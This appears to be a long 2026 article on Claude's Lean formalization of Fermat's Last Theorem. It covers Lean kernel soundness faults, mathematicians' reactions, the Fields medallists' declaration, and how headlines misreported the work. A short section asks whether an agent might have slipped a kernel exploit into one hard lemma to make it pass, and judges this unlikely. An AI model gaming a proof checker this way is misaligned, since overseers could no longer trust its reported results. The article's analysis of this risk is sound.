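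A fault in the kernel is more serious, because it can let a false proof through without any extra axiom. Lean's developers fixed several such faults in the weeks around Claude's run. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) and *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describe these faults, among others, and discuss nanoda, an independent version of Lean's kernel written in Rust.

| Kernel fault | Date of repair | Would another safeguard have helped? |
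|---|---|---|
| Malicious code running alongside the kernel could trick it | 22 July | Yes, the comparator |
| The kernel skipped a check on some nested data types | 28 July | Yes, an up-to-date nanoda, but not the comparator alone |
| Stored results of earlier comparisons could affect later ones | 21 August | Yes, nanoda |
| A counter in the computer's memory could overflow | 21 August | Yes, nanoda |
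| The kernel could misjudge whether something was a proposition | 21 August | Not nanoda, which accepted the same false proof |

AI systems helped to find several of these faults. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof, produced with AI assistance, revealed the fault with nested data types. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, describes the episode in excerpts posted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The disproof contained no `sorry`, and it passed both Lean and a week-old copy of nanoda by exploiting two unrelated bugs. De Moura concludes that a second checker is still a good safeguard, provided that people use current versions of both.

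Anthropic ran a second kernel, nanoda, on the released files, and nanoda accepted every declaration. The company had modified nanoda to run faster, but it has published the changes and says they do not affect the rules for accepting a proof. Buzzard does not mention running nanoda, so the evidence from nanoda comes from Anthropic itself.

The fault with propositions is the hardest to rule out, because both kernels had it. Lean 4.33.1 contains the fix, but Anthropic gives its version only as 4.33, which could mean 4.33.0 or 4.33.1. Lean's developers believe a third checker, lean4lean, never had this fault, but Anthropic does not report using that checker.

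### How much doubt is left

People often notice a fault in a proof checker because it allows a proof of something absurd, such as 0 = 1. FLT is true, so a bogus proof of it would not be noticed that way. But a fault of this kind can be used to prove anything, so an agent that had found one would hardly have needed 29,511 theorems. A more realistic worry is that an agent got stuck on one hard lemma, used an exploit there, and proved the rest properly. The exploit would have had to work on both Lean's kernel and nanoda. The known exploits are deliberate constructions that an agent would be very unlikely to write by accident.

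It is therefore reasonable to treat FLT as formally proved for every exponent, from the same three axioms that Mathlib uses. The small remaining doubt is about the checking software, and anyone with a large enough computer could reduce that doubt by running lean4lean on the public code.

The computer check does not cover the general theorems of Mazur, Ribet and others, since Claude proved only special cases. The project's documentation warns that none of these cases "should be cited as a formalisation of the general classical theorem".

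## What other mathematicians said

On 9 September, five days after Anthropic's announcement, two bloggers who don't work for the company described how mathematicians had reacted. David Bailey, a computational mathematician who writes the Math Scholar blog, said the news had "shocked the mathematical community". Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, said in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), on the Computational Complexity blog, that it had "hardly caused a stir".

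Bailey and Fortnow probably had different people in mind. Bailey writes that researchers in the field had not expected a computer-verified proof of FLT in the foreseeable future, which fits Buzzard's doubts in April. Fortnow was writing for theoretical computer scientists the day after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and checking an old theorem was minor news compared with a new result that important.

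### Refereeing and errors

Anthropic expects fast formalization to expose errors in published mathematics and reduce referees' work, and Buzzard agrees. Before Claude's run, Andrew Granville, a number theorist at the University of Montreal, said in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* that he suspected problems even in some of the best-known human proofs, and that some famous papers were wrong because of "little linguistic issues".

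Live Science cites Wiles's proof as perhaps the best-known example, but it doesn't fit well. The 1993 gap was in the mathematics rather than the wording, and a reviewer caught it before publication, although the refereeing took several mathematicians months.

Bailey's better example is the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers usually stack oranges. Thomas Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998, with 250 pages of notes and three gigabytes of code, data and results. The *Annals of Mathematics* hesitated before accepting Hales's paper. After that controversy, Hales set up a project to formalize the proof, which ran from 2003 to 2014. The formal check resolved a real doubt about the proof, unlike Claude's check of FLT.

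Because referees don't have Anthropic's computing power, the company's researchers tried a smaller project using three personal Claude subscriptions and the Prove2Me platform. In three days, the agents formalized Vinogradov's three primes theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Anthropic concludes that consumer subscriptions could be enough to formalize major results, given the right software. But Vinogradov's theorem dates from 1937 and textbooks explain it in detail, so a new paper that skips steps and relies on unpublished lemmas would be a harder test.

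A referee who receives Lean code must still check that it states the right theorem. Jason Rute, who works on AI for theorem proving, gave a tiny example in September 2025, in a discussion of autoformalizers preserved in the Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2025). Suppose an AI system needs the fact that one half is less than one, and writes this:

```lean
theorem half_less_than_one : 1/2 < 1 := by norm_num
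```

Lean accepts the line. But the line doesn't specify what kind of numbers it uses, so Lean treats them as whole numbers, and whole-number division rounds down. 1/2 is therefore 0, and the theorem states that 0 is less than 1.

Rute was asking about a system that worked mainly upwards from the smallest lemmas. He suggested that its errors may compound if it keeps the first version of each lemma it can prove. Claude's agents were better protected because they were working towards a goal that people had written. An agent that needed a fact about ½ could not have finished its proof with a fact about 0. But if the same slip occurred in the main theorem of a new paper, Lean would not detect it, so a human reader would have to.

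Referees also judge whether a result is worth publishing. Oum Sang-il, who leads a discrete mathematics group at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science, raises this problem in an interview with 정 (2026), *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다*. He describes a growing number of papers in which people without mathematical training use a language model to find a counterexample to some small problem, often without understanding it. Lean could confirm that such a counterexample is correct, but an editor would still have to decide whether anyone needs it. If correct proofs become easy to produce, editors will probably have to make that decision more often.

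### Reusing 13 million lines

Anthropic concedes in its notes on the run that the code is "not yet in a form Mathlib would accept". Mathlib's standards come partly from its design. Rothgang says in *Growing mathlib*, a set of seminar slides from the University of Bonn, that Mathlib is a single library because any part of mathematics might be useful in combination with any other. Its parts therefore have to be compatible, whereas the code written by Claude's agents only had to work together.

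| | Mathlib | Claude's proof of FLT |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of Lean | About 2 million in Rothgang's slides | About 13 million |
| Theorems | 230,000 | 29,511, plus about 533,000 supporting lemmas |
| Authors | 650 contributors | Dozens of Claude agents, with 106 files adapted from human projects |
| Who accepts new material | 26 maintainers | Other agents, and the platform's automatic checks |

By Buzzard's count, Mathlib has grown by an average of about 265,000 lines a year. At that pace, adding the 10.5 million lines that remain after removing the boilerplate would take 40 years. Each of the 26 maintainers would have to approve about 400,000 lines.

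The supporting lemmas are another obstacle. There are about 18 for each theorem, and they are local to the files that contain the proofs. Someone writing for Mathlib would try to pick out the lemmas with wider uses and state each once, where others could find it.

Fortnow mentions the de Bruijn factor, the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one, which is useful for judging how far somebody could shorten the code. At 40 lines per printed page, Buzzard's estimate of 2,000 to 3,000 pages for the full human proof comes to 80,000 to 120,000 lines. Claude's code without boilerplate is roughly 90 to 130 times as long. That is a high factor, but one of Fortnow's readers reports factors of around 1,000 for some AI-assisted formalizations about Turing machines, the simple models of computers used in complexity theory.

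Another reader points to a largely AI-written library of complexity theory and finds that heavy use of AI affects the size of the code much more than the subject does. If that holds for FLT too, much of the length comes from the way Claude writes, and a patient editor could remove it. But the easy cuts, removing the boilerplate and the one line in five that Claude estimates to be a copy, would still leave roughly 8 million lines, more than three times the size of Mathlib.

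The best reply to all this is that people may not be the main users. On Prove2Me, an AI agent can use a statement without reading its proof, so ugly code is not a problem for it if the statement is clear. DAPLab reports that the platform is now open to everyone and has 186 "missions", or formalization projects, in fields from number theory to algebraic topology.

DAPLab names Tianyi Peng, Shuze Chen, Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha as builders of Prove2Me. Peng leads a group at Columbia and also works for Anthropic, and Chen belongs to the same laboratory. Yuen, a theoretical computer scientist at Columbia, and Marwaha both work on quantum computing. All four stand to benefit if other people adopt the platform.

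DAPLab claims more broadly that the environments in which agents work "matter as much as the models themselves". Its evidence is that the attempts on FLT failed without the Prove2Me platform and succeeded with it. This makes a good case that coordination matters, but it doesn't show that it matters as much as the model. Supporting that claim would also require testing how far a weaker model gets with FLT on Prove2Me.

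Anthropic also offers research grants, which it says could pay for improvements to Lean or Mathlib. Mathlib is short of reviewers, so funding reviews might help it more than the 13 million lines.

### People who formalize by hand

Fortnow argues that nobody needs to write Lean code any more, just as nobody needs to write Python, because AI can generate both. He had just read *The Proof in the Code*, Kevin Hartnett's 2026 history of Lean, whose best chapters, in his view, describe large formalization projects. Peter Scholze started one such project because he wanted to be sure of one of his difficult proofs. In another, Terence Tao formalized a result he had proved with three colleagues on the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, to show that it could be done. Both projects depended on teams of volunteers to fill in the details.

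Bailey quotes Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, on what that teamwork was like. More than 20 people contributed small pieces to the Freiman–Ruzsa proof. Tao didn't have to trust them or read their work line by line, because Lean checked it. He described a division of labour in which some people oversee the mathematical direction and others turn the pieces into formal proofs. Bailey calls the interview recent and notes that it predates Anthropic's announcement. It is from 2024, so it is not a comment on Claude.

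Claude's agents did all the work of Tao's second group and most of the work of his first, since they also decided which intermediate statements to prove.

One of Fortnow's readers objects that "unless you know lean, you don't know what you have formalized". The reader argues that a mistake in a Python program may cause a tolerable bug, but a mistake in a definition can make everything built on it wrong. The same is true of a theorem's assumptions. If a theorem begins "let n be a whole number less than 3 and greater than 5", Lean will accept any conclusion about n, because no such number exists, and the theorem will be true but worthless. A person who knows Lean would spot this quickly in a short statement, but might not if the contradiction were spread over several pages of definitions.

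So the remaining work is reading and judging statements, which requires people who know Lean. But most people learn a formal language by writing in it, a difficulty that neither Fortnow nor his reader discusses. The stated purpose of Buzzard's blog, Xena, is to train mathematics undergraduates to formalize. These students may need to keep writing formal proofs themselves for practice, even though an AI system could do it faster.

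In some fields, people had done little formalization for AI to displace. Another of Fortnow's readers formalized parts of complexity theory years ago, including a universal Turing machine, then advised colleagues not to try because it was "too painful". The reader who mentioned the factors of 1,000 replied that the bookkeeping is still painful, but language models now make it possible.

### Does a checked proof add understanding?

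Before Claude's run, David Bessis, a former research mathematician who now writes about the subject, had already called it a misconception to see mathematics as churning out theorems from given rules, Physics World reports. People cannot always follow a proof that Lean can verify, so mathematicians may lose the insight they usually get from a new proof. Claude's code is an extreme case, since Claude itself judged the result unreadable as mathematics.

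One of Fortnow's readers makes a milder comparison, to the Risch algorithm, which computers use to find integrals. The reader says the algorithm gives no insight into why an answer is right, but people who just need the answer are glad to have it.

Anthropic largely accepts the objection. The company writes that it does not think a formalized proof "should replace a human-understandable exposition", and it expects mathematicians to publish the two side by side. But it adds that formalization may be the only feasible way for mathematicians to keep up with what AI produces. If AI produces more than people can check, it also produces more than they can read, so publishing an exposition alongside each formalized proof will help only if someone has time to read it.

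Fortnow writes that mathematicians and companies in the Navier–Stokes work used Lean as a "time-stamp", to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form that others could follow. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who was working on the same problem with Levent Alpöge, held back one result because Lean had not finished verifying it. Once a team has secured the credit, it has less reason to hurry with the explanation. With FLT, Wiles received credit for the theorem long ago, and the explanation came before the formalization.

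The formal proof can help people understand FLT. In a Hacker News discussion under a link posted by jlebar (2026), a user called fspeech described making human-readable tutorials from the proof. In this user's experience, AI agents know a lot of mathematics but are not good at it, and would struggle to write such tutorials without a proof outline to follow. Anthropic's written walk-through serves a similar purpose.

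To show that the structure attached to the Frey curve does not break into pieces, mathematicians usually cite a theorem that Mazur published in 1978, which relies on a technique called formal immersion. During the run, a human reviewer remarked that Claude's agents had not used it. One agent reread the finished statements and agreed, finding that they had followed an argument from Mazur's 1977 paper, which doesn't need formal immersion. The claim about what mathematicians usually cite is Claude's own impression, and Anthropic has not verified the mathematics in these excerpts. A specialist might like to know which argument the proof used, and checking the proof in Lean would not have shown this.

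### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration saying that AI companies' push to solve mathematical problems as a benchmark harms mathematics and the people who practise it. The signatories include Tao, Scholze, Maryna Viazovska and Pierre Deligne (Cornelißen, 2026, *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*). The medallists accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but they object that "solving problems is only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

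第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告：AI与数学正在出现“严重错位”* (2026), a report by a Chinese business news outlet, explains the Fields medallists' reasoning in more detail. Mathematicians treat famous problems as landmarks because solving one has usually produced a new method or idea. Other people then lecture on that idea, discuss it and simplify it until it can appear in a textbook, which can take decades. The medallists fear that if companies produce verdicts of "true" and "false" ever faster, they may destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. Rushed announcements also leave little time to identify what is new in a proof or to cite earlier work properly. The medallists worry about students too, since teachers set problems mainly to develop students' abilities and only partly to get answers.

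This complaint is about AI and open problems in general, and FLT has not been an open problem since the 1990s. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, connects the declaration with AI's solution of one of the biggest open problems in mathematics. The timing could wrongly suggest that the declaration was about FLT, because Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, writes that it grew out of discussions over the previous week, which would have begun at about the time of Anthropic's announcement. But OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result came out in the middle of that week.

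One part of the argument applies to FLT. Buzzard described Wiedijk's list of 100 theorems as a "20-year-old benchmark", which Claude had now completed. A critic could say that Anthropic chose a famous item on a list and left slower, more useful work, such as general definitions for Mathlib, to other people. But the harm is much smaller than the one the medallists describe, because Claude's run did not take a landmark away from anybody and Buzzard can continue his project.

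More than 7,000 people had signed the declaration within a week. Oum called the declaration timely. He said that mathematicians traditionally take their time over a paper, develop its ideas further and then give talks so that others can build on them. He saw very little of this in the news about AI solutions. Hyunwoo Kwon, a doctoral student in applied mathematics at Brown University, was more concerned about beginners. He told 정 that students used to learn by getting stuck on exercises, and that getting one answer immediately from a language model makes it tempting not to look for others.

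In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician who does AI research at Google DeepMind, replies that the objections "will not age well". Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but thinks that what counts as understanding changes over time. His best example is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof took decades and fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He writes that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces, and that this is not necessarily a fault.

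Nguyen's employer competes in the race that the medallists criticize, but the example of the finite simple groups is fair. It doesn't fully answer their point, though. The mathematicians who classified those groups wrote the proof themselves, so someone had thought through each part. With an AI proof, a community that understands it has to form afterwards, and its members would need time to read the proof and some reward for doing so. The medallists expect the race to take away both.

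Tim Gowers, also a Fields medallist, refused to sign and explained why in a blog post on 17 September. Tao had made a calmer version of the argument before the FLT announcement. In a talk at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, reported in The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, he compared the present with the crisis of the early 20th century, when paradoxes forced mathematicians to re-examine their basic assumptions. That crisis left mathematics with stronger foundations, and Tao was cautiously optimistic that this one would also do some good.

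### November: MIT and the *Financial Times*

By November the argument had moved even further from FLT. On 16 November, Hartnett moderated a discussion among four mathematicians about the future of their subject, before a packed lecture hall at MIT. Bryna Kra of Northwestern University said that mathematics had "changed more in the last two months than in the last 100 years". Buckmaster, another panellist, said, "For math to be important, it has to have human understanding." Both remarks are about AI mathematics as a whole. Chu (2026), in *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future*, introduces the event by describing the big open questions that AI agents were now settling within hours. Kra's "two months" was surely approximate, but it would have begun in mid-September, after Claude had formalized FLT.

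Michael Peel's report for the *Financial Times*, published in Russian translation in ИноСМИ's *Крик души ученых* (2026) on 29 November, also discusses newly proved theorems. It opens with Dong Ryul Kim, a young number theorist in London. In October, OpenAI released a proof of a case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, for a special class of objects called CM abelian varieties. The result let Kim remove some technical complications from his own research. He was pleased to have it, but found it strange not to know whether anybody had fully understood the proof.

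Ana Caraiani, Kim's supervisor, is a number theorist at Imperial College London, where Buzzard also works. Alpöge of Anthropic had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude that month. Caraiani regards it as in many ways a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people had built. She also wants people to keep control of where the subject goes. She uses an OpenAI model to check proofs and get routine technical results, but feels she should be doing the mathematics herself.

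Marcus du Sautoy, a mathematician at Oxford, was more enthusiastic. AI had helped him settle a conjecture he had worked on for 40 years, and he thinks he would otherwise have died without knowing the answer.

### Why the complaint weighs less for FLT

Kim can use OpenAI's result to simplify his research, but OpenAI has not clearly explained why the result is correct. FLT is different because number theorists had studied Wiles's argument for three decades before Claude began, and Claude worked from an exposition written for human readers. Mathematicians would understand FLT just as well if all 13 million lines of the formalization disappeared, whereas losing an AI system's computer-checked proof of a new theorem before anyone had read it would leave them knowing that the theorem was true but not why.

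FLT also went through the slow process that the medallists want to protect. Wiles's proof introduced new methods for showing that elliptic curves are modular. Other mathematicians explained those methods, and Khare, Wintenberger and others extended them. All of this happened before Anthropic chose the theorem.

Experts understand the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem collectively, but probably few have worked through all of its thousands of pages. These experts wrote the papers that Claude worked from, so a reader who gets lost in Claude's version of Mazur's theorem can read Mazur's paper or ask a number theorist who knows it. For a new proof that exists only as machine-written code, there may be no paper to read and nobody to ask.

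## How headlines turned a formalization into a solution

Mathematicians disagreed about the value of Claude's proof, but they all knew that FLT had been solved in the 1990s. A reader who saw only Decrypt's headline, "AI Just Solved a 350-Year-Old Math Problem", would have thought the problem had still been open.

A search for headlines about the proof found fifteen, in six languages. Eleven were accurate, two were ambiguous, and two, including Decrypt's, were false. A search finds some outlets and languages more easily than others, so these counts do not measure the press as a whole. Seven of the headlines are in English, four are in Italian, and none are in Spanish, French, German or Chinese.

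### Accurate, ambiguous and false

A headline counts as accurate here if its wording fits formalizing or checking a known proof but not finding a new one. It is ambiguous if a reader could take it either way. It is false if a reader would naturally conclude that nobody had proved Fermat's Last Theorem before Claude.

Seven of the accurate headlines use the verb "formalize" or its equivalent. The first was SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic uses Claude to formalize proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem* (2026), published on the day of the announcement. New Scientist's headline, reproduced in WorldPing's *Fermat’s last theorem formalised by AI agents in just 11 days*, followed by the next day. The Russian-language NEWSru.co.il's *Claude за 11 дней формализовал доказательство Великой теоремы Ферма* (2026) says in its second paragraph that this is not a new proof. The subheading of Rossini's *Como o Claude Code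 formalizou o Último Teorema de Fermat* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante, says that humans had already solved the problem. The Italian newspaper Il Fatto Quotidiano also used the verb, in an article excerpted in Zazoom's *Claude formalizza in undici giorni la dimostrazione del Teorema di Fermat* (2026).

The other two headlines put "formalizes" in quotation marks to signal a technical term: Nature's *Anthropic AI ‘formalizes’ proof of Fermat’s last theorem in just 11 days* (2026) and TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* (Udinmwen, 2026).

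Four accurate headlines avoid the verb. Bailey wrote of "a formal proof". Two Italian technology sites used everyday words. HDblog wrote that Claude "verifies" the theorem, and Everyeye, as listed in Libero 24x7's *Un'intelligenza artificiale ha tradotto da sola il Teorema di Fermat*, wrote that an AI had "translated" it. The best of the eleven may be *Fermat*, from Maddmaths!, an Italian site that several mathematical societies support. Its full title means "Fermat: Wiles's proof was right, now AI says so too". It uses no technical terms and credits Wiles. Strictly, though, Lean confirmed the proof, not an AI.

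Some headlines were ambiguous. In *AI ‘proves’ Fermat’s Last Theorem!*, Spencer used quotation marks to warn readers not to take the verb literally. Readers who overlook the quotation marks in Nature's headline are not misled, but those who overlook Spencer's are left with the claim that AI proved the theorem. Nikitas (2026) combined both readings in a HuffPost Greece headline, *Η AI έβαλε τέλος σε έναν μαθηματικό εφιάλτη 358 ετών*. In the first half, AI puts an end to a 358-year mathematical nightmare, and in the second, Claude formalizes the theorem.

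The other false headline, besides Decrypt's, is from the Polish site Chip.pl: *Claude zrobił to, czego nie potrafili najwięksi naukowcy* ("Claude did what the greatest scientists could not"; Kowal, 2026). The only achievement the headline mentions is dealing with Fermat's theorem, which Wiles had already done. No human had finished formalizing FLT, but the headline doesn't mention formalization.

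In the table, a dash means that the detail is not known.

| Date (2026) | Outlet and language | Headline, with translation | Main verb | Names Wiles? | Does the text correct it? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Sept | SiliconANGLE, English | "Anthropic uses Claude to formalize proof of Fermat's Last Theorem" | formalize | Yes | Not needed | Accurate |
| By 5 Sept | New Scientist, in WorldPing, English | "Fermat's last theorem formalised by AI agents in just 11 days" | formalise | — | Not needed | Accurate |
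| By 6 Sept | Everyeye, in Libero 24x7, Italian | "Un'intelligenza artificiale ha tradotto da sola il Teorema di Fermat…" (An AI translated Fermat's theorem by itself) | translate | Yes | Not needed | Accurate |
| 6 Sept | NEWSru.co.il, Russian | "Claude за 11 дней формализовал доказательство Великой теоремы Ферма" (Claude formalized the proof of FLT in 11 days) | formalize | Yes | Not needed | Accurate |
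| 6 Sept | Nikitas, HuffPost Greece, Greek | "Η AI έβαλε τέλος σε έναν μαθηματικό εφιάλτη 358 ετών" (AI put an end to a 358-year mathematical nightmare), then "Το Claude επισημοποίησε το θεώρημα του Φερμά…" (Claude formalized Fermat's theorem) | put an end to; formalize | Yes | Yes | Ambiguous |
| 7 Sept | Nature, English | "Anthropic AI 'formalizes' proof of Fermat's last theorem in just 11 days" | formalize | — | Not needed | Accurate |
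| About 7 Sept | Spencer, English | "AI 'proves' Fermat's Last Theorem!" | prove | Yes | Yes | Ambiguous |
| 8 Sept | Maddmaths!, Italian | "Fermat: la dimostrazione di Wiles era giusta, ora lo dice anche l'AI" (Fermat: Wiles's proof was right, now AI says so too) | was right | Yes, in the headline | Not needed | Accurate |
| 9 Sept | Bailey, Math Scholar, English | "AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem" | complete | Yes | Not needed | Accurate |
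| 9 Sept | Il Fatto Quotidiano, in Zazoom, Italian | "Claude formalizza in undici giorni la dimostrazione del Teorema di Fermat…" (Claude formalizes the proof of Fermat's theorem in eleven days) | formalize | — | Not needed | Accurate |
| About 9 Sept | HDblog, in Zazoom, Italian | "Claude verifica il Teorema di Fermat: 10 anni di lavoro in 11 giorni" (Claude verifies Fermat's theorem: 10 years of work in 11 days) | verify | — | Not needed | Accurate |
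| 9 Sept | Rossini, Superinteressante, Portuguese | "Como o Claude Code formalizou o Último Teorema de Fermat" (How Claude Code formalized FLT) | formalize | Subheading credits "humans" | Not needed | Accurate |
| 12 Sept | Kowal, Chip.pl, Polish | "Claude zrobił to, czego nie potrafili najwięksi naukowcy" (Claude did what the greatest scientists could not), then "Błyskawicznie rozprawił się z wielkim twierdzeniem Fermata" (It made lightning-quick work of FLT) | did; made quick work of | Yes | Yes | False |
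| 13 Sept | Udinmwen, TechRadar, English | "Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude…" | formalize | — | Not needed | Accurate |
| — | Decrypt, English | "AI Just Solved a 350-Year-Old Math Problem" | solve | — | — | False |

At least eight of the fifteen articles name Wiles. Spencer, Nikitas and Kowal correct their own headlines early in the text. Spencer starts with "what did NOT happen here", Nikitas calls it an important clarification that AI discovered no new proof, and Kowal writes that Claude was not the first to prove the theorem. All three clearly understood the story, so ignorance does not explain their headlines.

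SiliconANGLE's headline is accurate, but its article contains errors. It describes the 13 million lines as the "largest-ever file of its kind", but they fill more than 60,000 files. It also calls Claude Fable 5.1 the immediate predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, a model from Anthropic's rival OpenAI.

### How the words shifted

Anthropic opened its announcement with "the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem". Without "computer-checked", the phrase would be false, because Wiles produced the first complete proof. Further down, the company calls Wiles's proof "the first correct proof of FLT". The announcement therefore describes two proofs, published about thirty years apart, as the first, and a hurried reader has only the adjective "computer-checked" to tell them apart.

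Other sentences in the announcement also depend on context. "Claude completed the proof in 11 days" is clear in a post about formalization, but quoted alone, it suggests that Wiles had left the proof unfinished.

The word "largely" was just as easy to lose. Anthropic's "largely autonomously" became "da sola", by itself, in Everyeye's headline.

The verb "prove" causes a different problem because it covers both finding a proof and producing one that someone else found. A student who writes out a correct proof of Pythagoras's theorem has proved it, although people have known the theorem for thousands of years. In this sense Claude proved FLT. Buzzard told Anthropic that the achievement "proves Fermat's Last Theorem", and Claude wrote in its log, which Spencer quotes, that the theorem "reads Proved on the site". An editor who ran the headline "Claude proves Fermat's Last Theorem" could cite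 both, but the headline would still mislead most readers, because they expect a proof in the news to be the first.

"Solved" is harder to defend, because Claude had a published account of the proof to work from. A student can solve a problem that others solved long ago, but not by copying the model answer into a different notation. Claude did solve smaller problems along the way, but not the 350-year-old one in Decrypt's headline. "Claude solved an open problem" would be false, because FLT was not open.

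The ages in the headlines reveal the mistake. The 358-year nightmare in the Greek headline runs from around 1637, when Fermat wrote his note, to 1995, when Wiles ended it by publishing his proof. Decrypt's round figure of 350 probably has the same origin, since by 2026 the problem was almost 390 years old. Rossini counted to the present and wrote "almost 400 years". TechRadar's summary confuses the age of the problem with that of the proof, describing Wiles's proof as "350-year-old" when it was 31.

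The correct verb, "formalize," can also mislead, because few people know its mathematical meaning. In everyday English, to formalize an agreement is to make it official. The Greek verb in Nikitas's headline, επισημοποιώ, has the same everyday sense, and Greeks use it for couples who make their relationship official. A reader could easily conclude that Fermat's theorem had been in doubt until Claude made it official. Because the opening is about the end of a nightmare, that reading is more natural than the correct one.

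Headline writers therefore have to choose between a correct word that few readers understand and a familiar word that misleads them. Maddmaths! and TechRadar avoided this choice. One of TechRadar's alternative titles, "A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code", shows that a proof already existed and roughly what happened to it.

### From Anthropic's text to a false headline

Kowal's article shows how a false headline can grow out of true sentences. It gives Anthropic's announcement as its only source, so the wording had a short way to travel:

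1. Anthropic wrote that "for over 350 years, generations of mathematicians searched for a proof", and then told the story of how Wiles found one.
2. Kowal wrote that for more than three centuries mathematicians "nie potrafili" (could not) find a full proof. In the next sentence, the problem is solved in the 1990s.
3. In the headline, Claude does what the greatest scientists "nie potrafili".

The same two Polish words appear in the text and the headline. In the text they describe mathematicians before Wiles, but the headline goes straight from their failure to Claude's success. The phrase is common, and nobody outside Chip.pl knows how the headline was written, but the simplest explanation is that someone shortened the story and left Wiles out.

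The second half of the headline, about lightning-quick work, invites readers to compare 11 days with three centuries, which means comparing the time taken to formalize a proof with the time taken to find one. Il Fatto Quotidiano more fairly compared Claude's 11 days with the ten years it says people expected a human team to need for the same job. Anthropic's announcement mentions only "years", so the ten is the newspaper's figure.

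### From an accurate headline to a false summary

The aggregator Zazoom introduced an error when it reposted Il Fatto Quotidiano's story. It kept the accurate headline but added a short summary that begins with the claim that an artificial intelligence "ha risolto" (has solved) Fermat's theorem in just eleven days. According to the summary, the discovery was announced in July, when a Nobel laureate in physics reported having contributed to the project.

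No Nobel laureate announced the proof of FLT, in July or at any other time. But the newspaper's article opens by recalling an unrelated story from July, in which a physics laureate had helped Claude to solve a puzzle in physics. Only after that does it turn to Fermat. The summary merges the two stories:

| Detail | In Il Fatto Quotidiano's text | In Zazoom's summary |
|---|---|---|
| What Claude solved | A puzzle in physics | Fermat's theorem |
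| What happened in July | The laureate's announcement about physics | The announcement about Fermat |
| What the laureate helped with | The physics puzzle | The Fermat project |

The article therefore already used the verb "solve", but about something else. Zazoom also used the sentence with "ha risolto" as the page's description, the text that search engines and social networks often display under a link. Many people who saw the link but did not open it would have read this false explanation under a correct headline.

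Zazoom does not say whether a person or a program wrote the summary. Automatic summaries can get the story right. HuffPost Greece printed one above Nikitas's article, with a warning that AI summaries may contain inaccuracies. The summary correctly explains that the work converted Wiles's existing proof into code, and it is more accurate than the headline above it.

### Corrections

The search found no published correction to any of the fifteen headlines. Chip.pl's page data show that Kowal's article was last changed 15 seconds after publication, so the site apparently never corrected the headline. NEWSru.co.il updated its article six minutes after posting it, but its headline was accurate.

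TechRadar gave one article three titles, apparently for different channels rather than as corrections. The Apple News title has "still took 11 days", which makes the job sound slow, while the title for web browsers has "just 11 days", which makes it sound fast, though neither is false.

Spencer, Nikitas and Kowal corrected the error in the text, so only people who opened the article saw the correction. More people see the headline, without the correction, in search results, aggregators and social media. Moving a few words from the text into the headline would have helped. "AI translates Wiles's proof of Fermat into code" is no longer than most of the headlines in the sample.

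A more effective correction had appeared a month earlier, about a different result. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), published on 10 August, described how Claude had tried and failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis but had made progress on a related question. The hypothesis is that all the relevant zeros of a certain function, meaning the inputs at which it equals zero, lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do, and Claude raised that lower bound to 67.2%.

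The obvious misreading was that Claude had solved the Riemann hypothesis, or was two-thirds of the way there. Scientific American rejected this in its headline, *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told the magazine that none of these approaches offered a path to the hypothesis itself. Even a figure of 100% would not prove it, because there are infinitely many zeros, so a few exceptions would make up 0% of the total.

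Maynard also praised Anthropic's August post for avoiding hype. The company was a little less careful in September, when it contrasted the Fermat work with "recent AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis" without mentioning that the August result concerned a related problem. A reader who had missed the August story could have thought that Claude had made progress on the hypothesis itself, and then wondered why Fermat should be any different.

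### Why people could believe it

By September 2026, a report that AI had solved a centuries-old mathematical problem fitted a pattern of recent results, though a few years earlier most readers would have found it unlikely. In July, Fortune (2026) had described how quickly the list of problems settled by AI was growing. OpenAI's model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May, and the latest addition was the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim in algebra.

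| Month | What AI did | New mathematics? |
|---|---|---|
| May | Disproved a conjecture of Erdős | Yes |
| July | Found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | Yes |
| August | Raised the lower bound for the zeros in the Riemann hypothesis | Yes, but the hypothesis stayed open |
| 4 September | Formalized FLT | No new proof |
| 8 September | Solved the Navier–Stokes problem | Yes |
| November | Proved the Riemann hypothesis | Yes |

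Five of these six announcements were about new mathematics, so a reader who assumed they all were would have been wrong only once. The form of Decrypt's headline would have suited the Erdős result, in which AI really had just settled an 80-year-old problem.

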